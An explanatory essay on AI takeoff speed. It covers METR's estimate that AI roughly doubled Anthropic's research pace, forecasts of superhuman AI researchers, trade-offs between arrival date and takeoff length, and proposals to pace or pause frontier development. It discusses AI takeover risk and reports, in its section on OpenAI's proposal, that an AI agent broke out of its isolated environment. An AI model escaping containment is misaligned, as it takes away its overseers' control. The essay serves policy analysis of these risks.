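METR has gathered the most direct evidence so far. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out whether AI was accelerating the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the effort was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. They held around fifteen interviews and looked at internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) notes that METR does not accept payment from AI companies, though it gets free use of their models.

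METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This fits METR's overall estimate that the pace is about twice what it was from March 2024 to October 2025. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but only at the current pace, since other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

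The 1.9 figure is fragile, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data and falling to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work.

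Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The researchers add that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. At least they don't seem to have found what they expected. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

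If METR is right, AI must be making researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms. To double the overall pace without extra compute, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast.
2. Algorithmic progress depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
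3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff report a twelvefold gain, which is close. Still, people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Cotra's second step also assumes that labour can replace experiments to some extent, which Epoch AI questions. But a two- to threefold acceleration in algorithmic progress would be evidence against the most severe bottlenecks, since it would reach or exceed the twofold ceiling that ρ = −1 implies.

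By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published a few weeks before METR's study, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but humans were still involved.

A month later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This may not be a contradiction. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could do a lot of that without changing the overall pace of progress, especially if progress would otherwise have slowed. DeepMind may also be behind Anthropic in automating research. Either way, the evidence for a large acceleration comes mainly from one company.

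### How opinion moved

In 2014 Bostrom thought that takeoff would probably be explosive. Over the next decade many researchers came to expect a more gradual takeoff. Christiano's 2018 essay and the work of AI Impacts gave them reasons to doubt sudden jumps, and language models improved fairly predictably as companies spent more on them. By the time Davidson's model appeared in 2023, a takeoff of several years was a mainstream expectation.

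Opinion then moved back towards a fast takeoff, but kept the gradualists' main idea. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI automates more and more of AI research, which speeds up progress so much that superintelligence arrives within a year of full automation. No single breakthrough is needed. People who now expect a fast takeoff mostly mean one that lasts months, rather than the minutes to days that Bostrom meant.

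After METR's study, Lifland and colleagues brought their forecasts forward sharply. Until then Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. Now they all think it will probably arrive in 2027. They estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate AI's skill at choosing which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
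| Extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only those runs of their own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because all of them rely heavily on Anthropic's data. The earliest date deserves less weight because it comes from a model in which the current speed-up had a less than 4% chance of happening. These dates are also only for the start of a takeoff, and the forecasters still need assumptions about r to predict what happens next. They cite a toy model by Davidson in which superintelligence is about a year away, but only if the software loop accelerates.

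Christiano, who spent years arguing for slow takeoff, now gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. This is not much of a departure from his earlier view of the pace of research. In his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, he described the pace doubling, then doubling again after six months and again after another three. If the first doubling happened around November 2026, as METR's estimate for Anthropic might suggest, research would be going eight times as fast by August 2027. Superintelligence by the end of that year would be consistent with his 2021 model.

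His view of the economy is harder to reconcile with the new forecast, because superintelligence in 2027 would leave no time for weaker AI to transform the world first. He has mostly changed his expected date, but he now gives a one-in-three chance to a scenario in which one of the main predictions of his slow-takeoff view would be wrong. He told Patel that the risk of AI taking over within the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

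In their debate, also with Patel, Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed mainly about the software loop. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes it as AI using a fixed pool of chips and data so much more efficiently that it makes perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak to be highly confident that this will happen, and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that a large acceleration will probably follow. He therefore puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%, while Erdil puts it at about 20%.

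Davidson and Erdil both said the gap between their estimates was not huge, and for planning purposes they seem right. Even Erdil's figure is far too high for anyone to ignore a takeoff of under a year. Better evidence could narrow the gap, but most of it is inside the AI companies, including the measurements Davidson has asked for and the material Anthropic redacted.

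## How the arrival date changes a plan, and whether it can be traded for a slower takeoff

Planners need to know when takeoff will start, however long it lasts. The date limits how much they can prepare and affects which country and company will be in the lead. OpenAI once argued that an early start was desirable because it would make a slow takeoff more likely.

### What the date decides

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three futures, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. If the date is 2027, safety plans have to rely on people and techniques that are ready now. Teaching students about AI risk is much more useful if they have until 2035 to become researchers, and backing a candidate for junior political office is much more useful if the candidate has the years it takes to reach a position of influence. An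 AI safety community in China would also take a long time to build, and would matter more if AGI came late, when China is more likely to lead. By contrast, shares in today's leading AI companies are most useful if AGI comes soon, before a downturn or a new competitor can wipe out their value.

One Forethought researcher puts the chance that the US beats China to AGI at 95% for the 2027 scenario, 80% for 2035 and 50% for 2045. Even within the US, the leader in 2035 might be a new company or a government project. Many safety researchers now work at or with the leading companies, and they could lose much of their influence if the leader changes.

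### The forecasts behind early funding

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made the arrival date the starting point of his essay series *The Most Important Century*. He put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He argued that if these estimates were right, people alive today might have an unusual influence over the whole future of civilisation and should start preparing long before they could be sure.

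Karnofsky drew heavily on a 2020 forecast by Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, using the human brain and biological evolution as reference points, and then estimated when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it. The median estimate was around 2050. Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority in 2016, when Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. Cotra's forecast gave Open Philanthropy a more careful basis for that judgement and for deciding how much priority AI deserved compared with other causes.

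These dates are now outdated. By 2022 Cotra had moved the median to about 2040, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027. But for Open Philanthropy, a 10% chance within two decades was enough to justify spending money immediately, and moving the median by ten years would hardly have changed that decision.

Karnofsky's case also relied on speed. He expected that AI able to automate science would help build more and better AI, which could bring a radically unfamiliar future much sooner than most people imagined. If he had expected that change to take three hundred years, an arrival date of 2060 wouldn't have made this the most important century.

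### Where effort does the most good

Leverage is how much good a given effort does if a particular scenario turns out to be the real one. People often argue that early scenarios offer the most leverage, because fewer people are preparing for them and the risk of AI takeover is higher. Forethought points out that preventing a takeover is only as valuable as the future it saves:

benefit = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

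Two researchers each estimated the second factor as the chance of a near-best future, which they got by multiplying four probabilities. These are one researcher's figures:

| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| People with good enough values having power | 57% | 65% | 55% |
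| Those people reflecting and bargaining well | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| **All four** | **21%** | **27%** | **16%** |

(Forethought gives 14% for 2045, but the four figures multiply to 16%.)

The main problem in the 2027 scenario is the danger that a very small group seizes power during a fast takeoff, while in the 2045 scenario it is the greater influence of authoritarian governments. By this researcher's estimates, the future is worth about 1.3 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one. The other researcher's estimates are much lower, at 4.4% for 2027 and 6.8% for 2035, but the ratio is similar, at about 1.5. A project aimed at the 2027 scenario must therefore cut takeover risk by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to do as much good as one that cuts it by one point in the 2035 scenario.

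The formula is more dependable than the numbers put into it, which both researchers describe as guesses. They say that on a different day they might have rated the future highest in the 2027 scenario.

Forethought finds it plausible that people who already know the field and can start work today would meet the higher bar. If AI research is automated by 2027, there will be too few such people, and governments will have done little to help. Forethought advises funders, by contrast, to concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035. It's hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, because new organisations need staff and the staff need training. A later date also gives money time to grow. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which supports a lot of AI safety work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would multiply by between two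 and six from 2027 to 2035. If takeoff were slower as well, funders could pay for large numbers of AI systems to do research, without having to find or train people.

For other problems, such as preventing coups or improving public debate, it tentatively favours dates around 2045. Work on these problems is wasted if AI takes over, and a society with more time to prepare is more likely to prevent a takeover.

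None of this accounts for how likely each scenario is. Someone who thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035 should choose the 2027 project even if it would cut risk by only about three-quarters as much as the 2035 project. Since Forethought published its calculation in January 2026, METR's findings have made 2027 look considerably more likely, which strengthens the case for preparing for the early scenario, even for funders.

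### OpenAI's case for arriving early

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) favored a gradual transition, because a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe and would give society time to adapt. Many people at OpenAI believed that "the safest quadrant" was short timelines with slow takeoff (early and slow in the table of four worlds), according to a passage quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*.

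A late, slow takeoff seems better still, since it would last as long and leave more time beforehand, but OpenAI thought a slow takeoff would be harder to get later. One reason was that only a handful of companies could build the strongest models in 2023, and they could agree to slow down more easily than a larger, more varied group.

The other reason was compute overhang, which is available computing power that developers have not yet used to build the strongest AI it allows. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year and developers stop training larger models for three years. When they resume, they can immediately use eight times as much computing power, and abilities that would have emerged over three years might appear within months. If they had used the new chips as they became available, they would have reached AGI sooner, but with less unused computing power to speed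 up takeoff.

A commenter on the LessWrong post objected to OpenAI's argument, saying that if AGI came very soon, developers would not yet have spent as much on computing power as they could, so the overhang of unused computing power would be large. The same commenter later separated two ways of reaching AGI in ten years. Developers could work steadily for the whole decade, or they could stop for ten years and then build AGI almost immediately. Only the long stop leaves a large overhang. OpenAI's argument is therefore a much better case against pausing than for wanting AGI early.

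### Six months for three

Suppose AGI is due in January 2030 and superintelligence six months later. If developers race, AGI arrives in July 2029 but takeoff lasts nine months, so superintelligence arrives in April 2030. Racing therefore loses six months before takeoff and gains three during it. That trade is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is more than twice as valuable as a month before it.

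Two to one is a reasonable exchange rate if chips and algorithms contribute equally to progress. A six-month halt would stop work on algorithms while chips kept accumulating. When developers resumed, they would quickly recover the half of the progress that comes from chips, so the halt would delay them by only three months.

A month during takeoff could easily be worth more than two months before it, because researchers would have far stronger systems to study and many more people would be working on safety. But some jobs, such as training specialists or protecting data centres from foreign spies, take years even when everyone is alarmed. Anyone whose plan depends on those jobs should be reluctant to accept an earlier arrival date in exchange for a slower takeoff.

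It's also unclear how much computing power would accumulate during a pause. Companies buy chips because they expect to make money from better AI, so a long pause would discourage them from buying more. They would still need chips to serve customers, though, and could use those for training later. Any stockpile would shorten takeoff only if it still existed when takeoff started. If developers had paused in 2023 and resumed a year later, they would probably have used up the stockpile long before AGI.

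Racing may also increase the supply of chips. Another commenter on the LessWrong post asked why someone worried about an overhang would raise money to manufacture AI chips, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was doing. Popular products have a similar effect because they attract investment and competitors. If racing speeds up chip production as much as chip use, AGI comes sooner without a slower takeoff.

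A company also can't simply choose how fast takeoff will be. If AI can keep improving its own software on existing chips, takeoff could be fast even if there are no unused chips. Companies could agree to slow down at that point, but racing to get there first does little to build the trust they would need.

OpenAI's argument hasn't been fairly tested, because nobody can observe the takeoff that would have followed a slower approach. But by late 2026 AGI seemed close, and METR had found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, so an early arrival followed by a slow takeoff looks less likely than it did in 2023.

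### Why an early date is still bad news

Forethought expects takeoff to be faster if AGI arrives early, which seems to contradict OpenAI. Forethought gives two reasons. AI companies will probably automate software research before the slower work of designing and making chips, so an early takeoff is more likely to be driven by software improvements alone. Also, if improvements to AI are easy to find, AGI arrives early and takeoff is fast.

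Both organisations could be right, because OpenAI was talking about what racing causes, while Forethought is talking about what an early date is evidence of. These invented figures show how the two fit together:

| | Developers race | Developers hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **Improvements are easy to find** | AGI in January 2028, nine-month takeoff | AGI in July 2028, six-month takeoff |
| **Improvements are hard to find** | AGI in January 2038, takeoff of five years and three months | AGI in July 2038, five-year takeoff |

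In either row, racing makes AGI six months earlier and takeoff three months longer, as OpenAI hoped. But anyone who learns that AGI is coming in 2028 also learns that they are in the top row, so they should expect a fast takeoff that lasts months, even though racing slows it slightly. Developers can't move from the top row to the bottom one by waiting, because waiting doesn't make improvements harder to find.

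### What pacing would buy

By autumn 2026 the leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He continued the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects a complete pause because authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely.

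Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on the post wondered whether Anthropic had finished training one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway.

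Even if the delay is genuine, it gains little time. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this figure gives a slightly low estimate. Research continues during the delay, and Anthropic can use whatever it learns when training resumes.

Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before companies could use a significantly more capable model to help develop later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily. Lifland's estimates for these are larger:

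| Wait before a new model may do AI research | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI | Extra time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | About 2 weeks |
| 60–90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 1.5–3 months |

The last column is approximate because it subtracts one median from another. But it shows that a waiting period would lengthen takeoff as well as postpone it. This makes sense because having to use an older model slows progress more once AI does most of the research, and the delay recurs with each new generation.

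Under OpenAI's 2023 argument, getting more time during takeoff meant giving up time before it. A waiting period adds time to both, so nobody needs to know how much more valuable a month during takeoff is than a month before it. But companies would progress more slowly, and they might lose part of their lead over rivals who don't wait.

The 60–90-day estimate is generous, because it assumes that the rule covers every small improvement. All the estimates also depend on a model of a very fast takeoff. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted the AI Futures Project's model by assuming that AI is slower to learn hard-to-measure kinds of research judgement. That change moved the forecast for TED-AI from mid-2027 to February 2029, so the delays in the table are not precise to the week.

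Stronger measures could buy more time. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest barring companies from using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after it finishes training. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit the share of a company's computing power spent on improving capabilities. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year, which they think is probably too little to prevent a takeover. They want governments to use the year to agree on something more lasting. Elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider a combination of the two measures ideal, because a cap slows progress immediately and a waiting rule has more effect later.

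A cap would bring back the overhang problem, though. Larsen and Dean's example company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities. If the company followed a 15% cap and then abandoned the cap, it could more than quadruple its capabilities work almost immediately. That is a good reason for the independent audits they propose, and for a plan for the end of the cap.

In OpenAI's latest proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, rather than on how fast AI gets there. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score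 of how well a model predicts text.

If companies kept to such limits, the length of takeoff would depend on how quickly safety research advanced. This would slow takeoff much more directly than using up computing power early, and it would work whether or not AGI was near. But OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if they didn't. It has sometimes been willing to stop on its own. Constantin reports that in September it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models because an AI agent had broken out of its isolated environment.

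### The case for stopping now

Lifland thinks all of this is too little, because making the risk very small would probably take many years. The US isn't nearly that far ahead of China, so it can't get those years by slowing down unilaterally. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the US is serious about an international agreement.

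Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers a pause a blunder if it means halting progress and then resuming it from a worse position. He prefers pacing, which lets people speed up when they are comfortable with security and slow down when institutions can't cope. Both approaches raise worries about China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the US has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which matters more than a few months' lead in research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that going fast has drawbacks too. Anthropic hopes to lead the field so that others copy its safety practices, but its lead also encourages them to race.

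How a pause ends matters as much as when it starts. If it led to an agreement, governments could control how quickly anyone used the chips that had accumulated. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. That might still be quite fast because so many chips would be available, in which case the pause would have delayed takeoff but also shortened it.
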